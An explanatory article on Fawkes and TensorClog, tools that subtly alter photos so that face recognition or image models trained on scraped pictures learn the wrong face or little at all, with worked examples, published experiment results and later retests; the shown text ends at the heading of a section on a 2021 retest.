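# Fawkes and TensorClog: altering images to resist facial recognition and model training

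## How face recognition learns from online photos, and how altered photos can disrupt it

Fawkes and TensorClog are methods for altering images before someone else trains a machine-learning model on them, in order to spoil what the model learns. The changes should be too small for a person to notice. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a program that changes a person's photos so that a face recognition model trained on them fails to recognise that person in ordinary pictures. TensorClog, published a year earlier, changes images so that a neural network learns little from them. Both are responses to companies copying pictures from the web in bulk ("scraping") to build models, without asking the people who posted them or appear in them.

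Clearview AI, the best-known scraper of faces, is an American company that sells face search to police forces and other government agencies. An investigator uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the software returns possible matches from a database of images copied from the public internet. When the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about the company in the New York Times in January 2020, the database held about 3 billion photos. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) gave the company's own count as more than 60 billion images, and Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a company profile on a trade news site, put it at "70+ billion" in November 2026. These are counts of images, so the database covers fewer people. European regulators have fined Clearview nearly 100 million euros in total, but the database has kept growing.

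Clearview AI's customers include US Customs and Border Protection, which contracted for 15 licences for intelligence staff at its National Targeting Center, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The company is also testing a prototype that uses a face match to search the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, as Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* reported in September 2026. Clearview has not released the prototype to police.

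Security researchers write in terms of attack and defence, but the roles seem reversed to a reader who sides with the person in the photo. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, give the person who avoids recognition "the role of an attacker". Here, "user" means the person who alters images to protect them, and "tracker" means whoever collects images without permission and trains a model on them. The tracker may be a company, a government or an individual. The tools assume a tracker who gathers faces at scale. They offer very little protection against someone determined to find one particular person, because that searcher can hire a private investigator.

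### From a photo to a name

Two photos of the same person under different light can differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing pixels directly works badly. Modern systems instead turn each photo into a short list of numbers and compare the lists. In the process Wenger and colleagues describe, the operator collects images, and software finds each face, crops away the background and converts the crop to a standard form. A neural network called the feature extractor then turns the crop into a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, called the feature vector. Treated as coordinates, these numbers place each photo at a point in the feature space. Developers train the extractor so that photos of one person land close together there and photos of different people land far apart. Only these distances matter for the comparison, so no single coordinate has to correspond to a trait such as nose length.

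Next the operator builds a reference database by running labelled photos of known people through the extractor and storing each feature vector with a name. To identify a stranger, the system runs a new photo, called the query, through the same extractor and measures how far its vector is from the stored ones. This distance is either straight-line distance (L2) or cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. If the nearest stored vector is close enough, the system returns the name stored with it, and otherwise it returns no match.

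Suppose each vector had only two numbers. Alice's stored photo is at (0.9, 0.1), Bob's is at (0.1, 0.9), and the system accepts a match within a distance of 0.4. A street camera takes a new picture of Alice, which the extractor places at (0.85, 0.15). That is 0.07 from Alice's stored point and 1.06 from Bob's, so the system identifies her as Alice. Now suppose Alice had altered the stored photo before posting it, which moved its point to (0.2, 0.7). The street camera's picture, which she did not alter, is 0.85 from that point, so the system finds no match.

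Some trackers train a classifier instead of using this nearest-neighbour lookup. A classifier takes a feature vector and gives a score to every person on a fixed list. A plain classifier cannot report that a face matches nobody on the list, so if the altered photos have attached Alice's name to the wrong region of feature space, her new picture gets the name of whoever lies nearest. New people can be added to a lookup by storing their vectors, which suits a collection that grows by billions, while a classifier needs more training whenever the list changes.

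A posted photo can become a training image, which shapes the extractor, or a reference image, which sits in the database under a name. Social media supply both kinds, and government files such as passport and driving licence photos also supply many reference images. Query images come from police body cameras, shops, mug shots and the web. Some operators later reuse query images as reference images. Wenger and colleagues report that US Customs and Border Protection, for example, adds pictures of foreign travellers at the border to a larger government database.

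### How a network learns, and why trackers borrow one

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a face classifier, the loss is high when a photo of Alice gets a low score for "Alice". The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. TensorClog aims to keep the gradient close to zero, so that the parameters barely move and learning stalls whether or not the network has learnt anything useful.

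Training a good face extractor this way takes millions of labelled faces and a lot of computing. Many operators, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license one instead. Reusing a trained model like this is called transfer learning. Usually, the tracker leaves the extractor unchanged, adds a few layers on top, and trains only those layers on photos of the people they want to recognise.

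This limits what an altered photo can do, because the user's pictures do not change the extractor's parameters. They only determine which region of feature space the new layers assign to the user's name, and in a lookup they do not train anything. The alteration therefore has to make the extractor output a misleading vector. If a tracker trains an entire network from scratch, the altered photos can influence every layer, but the user knows less about the resulting model.

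Model builders' habit of borrowing public networks also helps the user. The user needs an extractor to compute an alteration, but the tracker's is usually secret. The user therefore computes it on a surrogate model, a public extractor that stands in for the secret one, and hopes the alteration transfers, meaning it also works on the tracker's model. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, consider transfer quite realistic when model builders start from standard public networks, because one can collect many of those networks and craft images that mislead all of them. They also cite tests in which such images proved brittle when the other side's architecture and training settings were unknown. Much of the later dispute over Fawkes is about which of these situations a real user faces.

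### Small changes to pixels, large moves in feature space

A change too faint to see can move a photo far across feature space, mostly because small changes to many numbers add up. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A gradient computed for these numbers, just as for the parameters, gives the direction in which to nudge each one.

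If the numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each affects some coordinate of the feature vector at a rate of only 0.001, then changing one number by 0.03 moves that coordinate by 0.00003. Changing all of them by 0.03, each in the direction the gradient gives, moves it by about 4.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. The rate of 0.001 is invented. Real networks also do not respond linearly to pixel changes, so in practice a program takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. But the arithmetic shows why ordinary camera grain leaves a face recognisable, while a calculated pattern no stronger than the grain may not.

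Papers in this field set a limit, called a perturbation budget, on how much an image may change, and they measure the change in ways that cannot be converted into one another. The simplest measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, written as ℓ∞. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means no value may change by more than 8, about 3 per cent of the range. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. DSSIM reverses the scale so that 0 means identical; a common formula is DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2. Shan and colleagues describe their changes, which have a DSSIM below 0.007, as imperceptible to the naked eye. By that formula, this is an SSIM above 0.986.

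SSIM matches human vision more closely than a pixel limit does. For example, random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by 8 counts as a change of 8/255 under a pixel limit, wherever it appears in the image. With SSIM's usual settings, the score for the same noise depends on the area around it. In a patch of hair, where neighbouring values might have a standard deviation of 40, SSIM stays near 0.98. On smooth skin with a standard deviation of 2, it drops to about 0.51, and a viewer would also be more likely to notice the noise there. Still, a good SSIM score does not prove that people will miss the change or be happy to post the altered photo.

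### Altering the query or altering the training data

Evasion means altering the image given to a finished model for identification. Shan and colleagues list earlier attempts: printed glasses that made the model identify the wearer as someone else, stickers with computed patterns on a hat, and bright patches on clothing. These make the wearer look odd on camera. Their designers also needed full access to the exact model, so a tracker could make them ineffective by updating it.

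Data poisoning happens earlier, when the user alters images that will end up in the tracker's training data. The resulting model later makes mistakes on unaltered pictures. This suits a person who posts photos but can't control street cameras. Strictly speaking, a tracker who only adds a photo to a lookup has not trained on it, but an altered reference photo has the same effect, as it did for Alice. Goldblum and colleagues treat both cases as poisoning.

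Someone who controls the labels on training photos can easily poison a face recognition model by labeling enough pictures of Bob as "Alice", so that the model learns the wrong face for Alice. Users rarely control the labels. Shan and colleagues point out that a user can alter her own images but cannot claim that they show another person. She can still use clean-label poisoning, which changes the images and leaves their labels correct.

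One standard recipe, feature collision, dates from 2018. The poisoner chooses a target photo *x*ₜ that the model should get wrong, takes a base photo *x*_b of someone or something else, and searches for an altered version *x* of the base photo that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖² + β‖*x* − *x*_b‖²

Here *f* is the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the altered photo and the target photo in feature space. The second is the squared pixel distance between the altered photo and the base photo, and β sets how heavily visible change is penalized. The altered photo looks like the base photo to a person, so its label still seems right, but its feature vector is close to the target's. With enough such images in the training data, the model assigns the base photo's label to that region of feature space, including the target photo.

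A clean-label attack alone would not protect anyone's face, because it makes the model misread only one picture chosen in advance, and a user needs the model to misread every future picture of them. Shan and colleagues add that clean-label attacks of the time had only a 30 per cent success rate when carried over to a different model, and that trackers could easily detect them by looking for anomalies in feature space. Fawkes also moves photos in feature space, but applies this to a person's whole set of photos.

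TensorClog is a form of availability poisoning, which tries to lower a model's accuracy in general. This is difficult because the poisoner has to predict the result of training. Goldblum and colleagues write poisoning as a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. In the inner problem, the tracker finds the parameters that give the lowest loss on the training data, including the poisoned images. In the outer problem, the poisoner looks for the images whose resulting parameters give the highest loss on normal test images. Solving this exactly would require retraining the network from scratch for each candidate change to the images, so practical methods approximate the inner problem or avoid it.

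A tracker is more likely to notice lowered accuracy than misidentification. Shan and colleagues argue that corrupting a user's data may alert the tracker and prompt stronger countermeasures, while a misled model appears to work because it correctly recognises the altered photos in its own collection. That seems right for a tracker who checks results person by person, but one with hundreds of millions of faces may never do so.

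## Making a model learn the wrong face: how Fawkes works

Fawkes alters every photo a person posts, using nearly the same arithmetic as feature collision. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020. They call the change to each photo a cloak and named the program after the Guy Fawkes mask in the graphic novel *V for Vendetta*.

The user, Alice, runs the program on her own computer before she posts any photos. She has a surrogate extractor and a public collection of labelled photos of other people, but she does not know who else is in the tracker's database. In the basic scenario, the tracker finds only cloaked photos of her. This assumption is unlikely to hold for anyone who has been online for years, and Shan and colleagues relax it in separate experiments with leaked, uncloaked photos.

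The tracker has plenty of computing power and may reuse an existing feature extractor or train a network from scratch. The threat model does not cover a social network that already holds Alice's original photos.

When Fawkes came out, the University of Chicago's computer science department said in a news release that cloaks cannot disrupt models already trained on unaltered photos, and have no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, "such as those used by law enforcement". The second claim is slightly oversimplified, because police forces also search Clearview's scraped photos, which cloaks could in principle affect. But cloaking a holiday picture does nothing about a mug shot or a driving licence photo.

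### Choosing a target

The most direct way to write down what Alice wants is to push each photo as far as possible from where it started:

maximise Dist(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ)), subject to DSSIM(*x*, *x* + δ) < ρ

Here *x* is one of her photos, δ is the cloak, *f* is the feature extractor, Dist is straight-line distance in feature space, and ρ is the perturbation budget. Shan and colleagues set ρ to 0.007.

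But this doesn't set a direction. Alice's photos might move in different directions, so the model would link her name to several regions of feature space, one of which might still be close to her real face. Shan and colleagues therefore choose another person, the target, and move all of Alice's photos towards that person's face in feature space.

To find a target, the program draws *K* people at random from the public collection and runs their photos through the extractor. It averages each person's feature vectors into a single point, the centroid *C*ₖ. Then it picks

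*T* = argmaxₖ min_{*x* ∈ *X*} Dist(*f*(*x*), *C*ₖ)

where *X* is the set of Alice's photos. For each candidate, the "min" finds the distance from the centroid to the nearest of Alice's photos. The "argmax" then picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest.

Suppose again that each feature vector has only two numbers. Alice has two photos, at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the program has drawn three candidates:

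| Candidate | Centroid | Distance to first photo | Distance to second photo | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | (3, −2) | 3.61 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Dev | (−6, 1) | 6.08 | 6.52 | 6.08 |
| Erik | (7, 6) | 9.22 | 8.51 | 8.51 |

Erik has the largest value in the last column, so he becomes the target.

The formula uses the nearest photo because the average distance could be large even if one photo were close to the candidate. For example, a candidate might look nothing like Alice in most of her photos but quite like her in one where she wears sunglasses. That photo would already be close to the target, so shifting it there would hardly change it, and the tracker would still have a useful picture of her.

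### Computing the cloak for each photo

Next, the program pairs each of Alice's photos with a randomly chosen photo of Erik, *x*_T, and looks for the cloak that brings the two closest together in feature space:

minimise Dist(*f*(*x*_T), *f*(*x* + δ)), subject to DSSIM(*x*, *x* + δ) < 0.007

Each cloak is specific to its photo. The same pixel changes would not have the same effect on a different picture of Alice, because the extractor's response to a pixel depends on the rest of the image. The random pairing should also spread her cloaked photos around Erik's region roughly as real photos of one person would be.

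Gradient methods do not handle a hard limit easily, so Shan and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty:

minimise Dist(*f*(*x*_T), *f*(*x* + δ)) + λ · max(DSSIM(*x*, *x* + δ) − 0.007, 0)

Fawkes adds no penalty until the DSSIM exceeds its budget of 0.007, whereas the feature-collision formula penalises every change to the picture. Beyond that budget, Fawkes adds λ times the excess to the sum it minimises. If λ were 1,000 (an invented value), a DSSIM of 0.009 would add 2, and the extra change would be worth making only if it brought the photo more than 2 units closer to Erik's.

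The search runs for 1,000 iterations with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. Each iteration uses the gradient to change the pixel values, while the extractor's parameters stay fixed.

The features of Alice's photo usually won't match Erik's exactly, because the budget runs out first. In the example, her photos might move from near (0, 0) toward (7, 6) and stop near (6, 5), while still looking like Alice to a person.

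### What the tracker's model learns

The tracker collects the cloaked photos, labels them "Alice" and trains a model. The photos labelled "Alice" all lie near (6, 5), and those of Ben, another person in the database, lie at (2, 1).

Now a street camera takes a picture of Alice. It has no cloak, so the extractor places it near her real features, at (0.3, 0.2). The distances to the two stored positions are

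- to "Alice": √((6 − 0.3)² + (5 − 0.2)²) = √55.53 ≈ 7.45
- to "Ben": √((2 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.2)²) = √3.53 ≈ 1.88

The model answers "Ben".

Erik plays no part in this calculation and does not have to be in the tracker's database, which helps because Alice cannot know who is in it. She only needs her name to be far from her own face, and Erik's photos gave the program a place to move her name. In their experiments, Shan and colleagues made sure that the target was not among the people the tracker's model could name. If Erik were among them, the model might sometimes mistake him for Alice, even though he never agreed to be a target.

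However, the cloak only works if someone else in the database is near Alice's real face. Suppose that Ben is not in the database and the only other person is Femi, at (−9, 0). The camera picture is now 9.30 from Femi and still 7.45 from "Alice". A classifier that has to name somebody will pick "Alice", the nearer of the two, so it identifies her correctly even though the cloak moved her photos as intended.

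Shan and colleagues measured this effect by building models that covered only a few people. When a model covered only Alice and one other person, cloaks protected 68 per cent of the test photos. When it covered more than six people, the figure rose above 99 per cent. These results are consistent with each additional person independently having a 68 per cent chance of lying closer to Alice's real face than her cloaked photos do. In that case, two others would protect her 90 per cent of the time and five others 99.7 per cent. Real faces are not independent draws, but the calculation shows why protection improves so quickly as the model covers more people.

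A lookup with a distance limit can also return "no match", so Alice depends on the other people in the tracker's data mainly when the model must always return a name.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LowKey*, a paper presenting a rival tool, that police departments often want a set of possible suspects. They criticised the Fawkes tests for counting only the top answer. A cloak can succeed by the measure that Shan and colleagues used and still leave Alice on a list of suspects. If the system lists the 50 nearest stored photos, her name stays off only if 50 photos of other people are closer to the camera picture than any of her cloaked ones. In the example, a list of just two names would include her.

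### Cloaks for an extractor the user has never seen

So far we have assumed that Alice and the tracker use the same feature extractor. If they do not, the cloak may greatly change the features that her surrogate model extracts from her photos but barely change those that the tracker's model extracts.

In a simplified example, one coordinate of the feature vector depends on four pixel values, and on Alice's surrogate it responds to them at rates of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The program raises the first and third pixels by 0.03 and lowers the second and fourth by 0.03, so each change raises the coordinate, for a total of 0.12. If the tracker's extractor has rates of +1, −1, +1 and +1, the fourth change lowers the coordinate instead, and the total increase is only 0.06. With rates of +1, +1, +1 and +1, the changes cancel completely.

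Two networks trained to recognise faces learn many of the same patterns, since both have to respond to features that really distinguish people. But each also learns faint patterns that happened to help on its own training photos. An optimiser that seeks the largest shift in features per unit of visible change will use either kind, and the patterns specific to one network often produce the same shift with less visible change. A plain cloak can therefore rely mostly on patterns specific to the surrogate network.

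Shan and colleagues deal with this by changing the surrogate. They put it through adversarial training, a technique that model builders normally use to protect their own networks against altered images. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that give a low loss even after someone has made the worst small change to each photo:

minimise over θ: Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(θ; *x* + δ, *y*)

Here *y* is the correct name and ε limits the size of the change. Throughout training, the program takes batches of photos, searches for the small alteration to each one that most raises the current network's loss, and then adjusts the parameters so that the network still gives the right name. A network that relies on fragile patterns keeps getting these altered photos wrong, so training pushes it towards features that a small change cannot easily disturb.

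Such a surrogate is harder to fool, but this helps Alice, because her cloaks need to work on other extractors. Changes to fragile features no longer fool it, so the optimiser has to use its budget on changes that affect sturdier features, which other extractors are more likely to use too. Shan and colleagues call the results robust cloaks. The developers can do the extra training once and distribute the trained extractor with the program, so Alice does not have to do it herself.

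Fawkes still relies on similarities between networks. Adversarial training removes the weaknesses that its own altered photos expose, but a tracker's extractor, perhaps trained years later on other data, may not respond to what remains.

### The 2020 experiments

Shan and colleagues tested cloaks on four feature extractors, made by training each of two network designs, Inception and DenseNet, on each of two large collections of face photos, VGGFace2 and WebFace. To simulate the tracker, they added a classification layer to an extractor and trained it to recognise the people in one of two smaller collections: PubFig, with 65 public figures, or FaceScrub, with 530. They cloaked the training photos of one person, the user, and left everyone else's unaltered. They then tested the trained model on uncloaked photos of the user. The protection rate is the share of these photos in which the model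 failed to identify the user.

When the user and the tracker used the same extractor, cloaks with a DSSIM budget of 0.007 gave complete protection on all four extractors. When the tracker used a different one, robust cloaks still gave at least 95 per cent protection. But the range of extractors was narrow. Each shared either its network design or its training photos with two of the other three, so most of the "unknown" extractors closely resembled the user's.

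The researchers also had the tracker train a whole network from scratch with the user's cloaked photos in the training set, and again reported at least 95 per cent protection, even though the network could learn from the cloaks directly. One person's photos are a tiny part of such a training set, so the network learns about faces almost entirely from other people's clean photos. As far as it does learn from the cloaked ones, training encourages it to treat the cloak itself as a sign of Alice, and her face in a camera picture has no cloak. Shan and colleagues also tested several ways of detecting or disrupting cloaks and found that the protection held up, but later work overturned this conclusion.

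The test that attracted the most attention used the commercial services Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and China's Face++. Nobody outside these companies knows which extractors they run, so this test was much closer to Alice's position. The researchers collected 82 photos of one of the paper's co-authors in varied lighting and poses. They uploaded 50 as training photos, with plain cloaks in one run and robust cloaks in another, and used the remaining 32, without cloaks, as test photos.

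| Service | Protection with plain cloaks | Protection with robust cloaks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

With 32 test photos, 34 per cent means 11 photos.

The comparison between plain and robust cloaks is the most convincing part. With the same person, photos and services, switching to robust cloaks raised protection on Face++ from none of the 32 photos to all of them. Chance can hardly explain that, so robust cloaks clearly transferred better, at least for this face and the services as they were then. It is harder to say why plain cloaks already worked on Azure. Perhaps its extractor happened to resemble the surrogate, but the experiment could not test this.

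The 100 per cent figures are much weaker evidence of how well Fawkes would protect people in general. Even if the 32 photos were independent samples, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. They were not independent because they all showed one person, and another person's face might have been harder to protect because of its starting position in feature space. Cherepanova and colleagues also object that the gallery, the set of stored photos the service searches, held only 50 images. Providers can also change a cloud service without notice, so a score from 2020 may not apply to the current version.

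Later tests were much less favourable. In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, a student project, Janssen and Carton (2021) ran a similar one-person test on Azure in January 2021, and the service identified all 31 of their test photos at every cloak strength. With a far larger gallery, Cherepanova and colleagues found that Amazon still recognised 77.5 per cent of Fawkes users' photos. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found that the first public version worked only against the extractor it was built on.

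These results seem to conflict with the finding that cloaks work better when the list of people is longer. Cherepanova and colleagues' gallery for Amazon included up to a million photos of strangers, which should have given the service plenty of chances to name someone else. Most likely, the cloaks moved the photos too little on Amazon's extractor. If a cloaked photo of Alice ends up at (0.5, 0.4) instead of (6, 5), it is only 0.28 from the camera picture, and hardly any stranger will be closer. A longer list therefore helps Alice only if the cloak transfers to the extractor being used.

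In January 2021, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed Azure's facial recognition model, and said their experiments suggested Microsoft had trained it to resist the released version of Fawkes. According to NDTV, Wenger, a co-author of the Fawkes paper, later told a reporter that nobody on the team knew what had happened, and that an update had since made Fawkes work on Azure again.

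### The program people downloaded

People had downloaded Fawkes nearly 100,000 times by 3 August 2020, according to UChicago CS. The program always differed slightly from the algorithm in the paper, and the differences grew over time. This matters when interpreting later tests, because most researchers tested the program, not the paper's algorithm.

Speed was one reason for it to differ. A thousand iterations for every photo takes a long time on a laptop, so the program offered several strengths with fewer steps. Janssen and Carton list the settings of version 0.3.1, and the main program file of a later release, Shan (2020), contains the newer ones:

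| Version | DSSIM limit | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, 2020 | 0.007 | 1,000 |
| 0.3.1, lowest setting | 0.002 | 20 |
| 0.3.1, middle setting | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.3.1, high setting | 0.008 | 500 |
| Later release, low setting | 0.004 | 40 |
| Later release, middle setting | 0.012 | 75 |
| Later release, high setting | 0.017 | 150 |

The later high setting allows about two and a half times the DSSIM that Shan and colleagues had described as imperceptible. In August 2020, a New York Times article had already described significant distortions in cloaked photos. The team responded with an update and blamed the problem partly on unusual samples in a public dataset. Janssen and Carton saw blue spots on faces at the 0.3.1 high setting that could pass for bruises. The developers knew that visible distortion was a problem, so they seem to have deliberately accepted more of it for better protection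 after the gentler cloaks had failed.

The later release also drops the target by default. It pushes each photo away from its own original features, which is the direct objective that the paper had replaced with a target. Wenger (2020), the file that computes the cloaks, minimises this sum:

10⁷ · max(DSSIM − ρ, 0)² − *w* · Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖² / ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*)‖

The first part penalizes visible change. The penalty is now squared, so it is small when the change goes slightly over the limit and large when it goes well over. The second part measures how far the photo has moved from its starting point, and the minus sign makes a larger move better. The sum over *i* covers the extractors in use, one at the low setting and two at the others. A cloak that moves the photo on two extractors at once should depend less on the quirks of either. During the search, the program raises the weight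 *w* while the DSSIM is well below the limit and lowers it when the DSSIM is well above, which keeps the search close to the limit.

Several smaller differences affect the result. The program finds and crops each face, resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels, and merges the altered face back into the photo, leaving the background unchanged. It caps the change to any pixel value at 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 6 per cent of the range. It uses the Adadelta optimiser instead of Adam. It keeps the version that moved furthest in feature space among those within 110 per cent of the DSSIM limit, so a finished photo can slightly exceed that limit.

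Dropping the target makes sense against a tracker who uses a lookup, because each stored photo only has to be far from Alice's real features, and her cloaked photos need not be near one another. A common direction may still help against a tracker who trains a classifier. Janssen and Carton found some sign of this with version 0.3.1 on Azure. At the middle setting, the service's average confidence in the correct identification was 96.6 per cent without cloaks, 92.6 per cent when each photo had a separate target and 88.9 per cent when all of them shared one. The shared target roughly doubled the drop but never prevented an identification.

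The newer objective also suggests a simple check of whether a face recognition system still matches a cloaked photo to its original. This is a hard case for the cloak because the two images are otherwise identical. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *AuraMask* with Fawkes at its high setting. ArcFace, a widely used extractor, still matched 86.4 per cent of the photos to their originals.

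## Making images hard to learn from: how TensorClog works

A tracker who trains on Fawkes photos gets a model that seems to work but has learnt the wrong face. TensorClog tries to prevent the training itself from succeeding. Shen, Zhu and Ma (2019) set three goals for the altered images in *TensorClog*: a network trained on them should make more mistakes, its training loss should level off at a high value, and the images should look unchanged. They expected the mistakes to make data collection less attractive, and the high loss to keep private information out of the network.

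The method isn't specific to faces. A survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describes one proposed use, in which a gallery app alters pictures just before the phone's owner posts them on social media.

### Keeping the gradient close to zero

TensorClog is designed to cause the vanishing gradient problem, in which gradients are so small that a network barely learns. Engineers usually try to avoid this problem. The name refers to tensors, the arrays of numbers in which software stores gradients and most other things in a network.

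As Ramirez and colleagues describe it, the method minimises the length of the gradient while penalising visible change. In symbols, that is roughly

minimise over δ: ‖∇_w *L*(*w*₀; *x* + δ, *y*)‖ + λ · *D*(*x*, *x* + δ)

Here *x* is the image, δ the change to it and *y* its label. *L* is the loss, and *w*₀ denotes the starting values of the parameters the tracker will train. The first term is the length of the gradient at those values. *D* measures how much the picture's structure has changed, so it is small when SSIM is high. λ sets how much weight visible change gets.

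The search computes two gradients, the second from the first. The program runs the image through a copy of the tracker's model, computes the gradient for the parameters and measures its length. Then it computes how that length would change if each pixel value rose slightly, and changes the pixel values to shorten the gradient. It repeats this many times, keeping the parameters fixed at *w*₀.

This is a clever way to avoid the bilevel problem, in which a poisoner has to predict the parameters that training will produce. If the parameters never leave their starting values, the user has nothing to predict. But the user has to know those starting values, and the formula only makes the gradient small there. Once the parameters have drifted some distance, the gradient can grow again.

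### An illustration with one trainable layer

Suppose the tracker borrows a feature extractor, leaves it unchanged, and trains a single layer on top to tell Alice from everyone else. The layer multiplies a photo's feature vector *z* by its weights *w* to get a score, *s* = *w* · *z*, and converts the score into a probability that the photo shows Alice, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For a photo labelled "Alice" the loss is −ln *p*, and the length of the gradient works out as

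(1 − *p*) · ‖*z*‖

The first factor is how wrong the layer still is about this photo, and the second is the length of the feature vector. Now suppose the user finds a change to the pixels that shrinks the feature vector to a fifth of its length without turning it. All the numbers here are invented:

| Photo | Feature length | *p* | Gradient length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
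| Altered | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The layer now assigns a lower probability to the photo showing Alice, so the loss is higher. The correction has shrunk to about a quarter of its earlier size, even though a higher loss would normally make it stronger.

The effect on learning is larger than that. One training step with a step size of 0.1 raises the score of the same photo by 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × ‖*z*‖². The vector's length is squared because it affects both the size of the correction and how much the corrected weights change the score. For the original photo, the increase is 0.1 × 0.40 × 25 = 1.0, which raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.80. For the altered photo, it is 0.1 × 0.48 × 1 = 0.048, which raises *p* from 0.52 to 0.53.

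There is another way to make the product small, which is to push *p* towards 1. A photo with a feature length of 5 and *p* = 0.98 has a gradient of only 0.1, because the layer already gets it right and has nothing to correct. Its loss is 0.02, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues wanted, but the gradient term rewards this solution just as much. (A later method, unlearnable examples, goes for the low loss deliberately.)

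Gradients can also cancel, because training software averages them over a batch of images. If altered photos of Alice and Bob had the same feature vector, their gradients would pull the weights in opposite directions. The layer would settle at *p* = 0.5 for both photos, with a loss of 0.69 on each, and more training would not lower the loss.

This would stall training much more firmly than short vectors can. A tracker can undo the shortening by multiplying all the features by five, or train with Adam, which takes relatively larger steps when gradients are small. If the loss stays high after long training, the altered images have probably become hard for the layer to tell apart, not just slow to learn from.

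### What the 2019 experiments found

Shen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, with 50,000 for training. Training on altered images raised the converged training loss by 300 per cent and the error on test images by 272 per cent. The altered images had an SSIM of 0.9905. By the formula given earlier, this is a DSSIM of about 0.005, which would fit within the 0.007 budget of the Fawkes paper.

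The damage may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because good image classifiers normally make few errors. If the normal error rate were 10 per cent, the altered images would raise it to about 37 per cent. The network would still classify nearly two pictures in three correctly, whereas a network that had learnt nothing would guess wrong nine times out of ten. Goldblum and colleagues called the method "only mildly successful" even under the conditions that suit it best.

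Shen and colleagues also ran tests in which the user had only limited information about the tracker's model. Another experiment, which they called a real-world application, came closer to what many trackers do by starting from networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes.

According to Ramirez and colleagues, TensorClog becomes drastically less effective when the user doesn't know the tracker's model. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that it works only against transfer learning with a known feature extractor that the tracker leaves unchanged. A public ImageNet network can meet that condition, but only if the user correctly guesses which one the tracker uses and the tracker doesn't retrain it.

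### Five things the user needs to know

Ramirez and colleagues write that the method depends on the input-output pairs, the model's architecture, its pretrained weights, and the trainable layer's initialisation function and initial values, all of which affect the gradient.

The input-output pairs are the training images with the labels that the tracker will give them. A photo of Alice with her dog on a beach might get the label "Alice" in one dataset and "dog" or "beach" in another. For the photo with a feature length of 5 and *p* = 0.98, the gradient is 0.1 if the tracker labels it "Alice", but 4.9 if the tracker labels it with someone else's name, because the layer's prediction is then badly wrong. To make gradients cancel, the user also needs to know what other images are in the batch.

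The architecture is how many layers the network has, what each one computes and how they connect. A user who doesn't know it can't derive the gradient and has to use a surrogate model.

Pretrained weights are the parameters of the borrowed extractor, and they determine which features it produces from a picture. In the illustration, the user shrank the feature vector from 5 to 1 on one particular extractor. On a different extractor, the same pixel changes might shrink it only from 5 to 4. Then *p* would be 0.58 and the gradient 1.68, not far below the 2.0 of the original photo. Fawkes has the same transfer problem, which Shan and colleagues addressed by computing cloaks on a sturdier surrogate. TensorClog has less room for error because it needs the gradient to be close to zero, while Fawkes only needs the cloaked photo to end up far from where it started, in almost any direction.

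The last two items, the initialisation function and the initial values, concern the new layer. Before training, the software fills this layer with random numbers. The initialisation function is the rule for drawing them, for example from a bell curve with a certain spread, and the initial values are the numbers drawn. They matter because they set *p* at the start. If the user expects *p* = 0.98 but the tracker's layer starts with values that give *p* = 0.30, the gradient is 3.5 instead of 0.1.

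A user who knows how the starting values are drawn, but not the values themselves, could generate many possible starting layers and look for pixel changes that work reasonably well on all of them. Shortening the feature vector would help. Because (1 − *p*) can never exceed 1, a photo with a feature length of 1 has a gradient below 1 whatever the starting values are. But a change that has to work for many starting layers will usually work less well for any one of them, or be easier to see.

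Of the five, the initial values seem the least realistic to ask for. Training software normally draws new ones for every run, so they don't exist yet when Alice posts her photo unless the tracker has fixed them in advance.

### The 2021 retest

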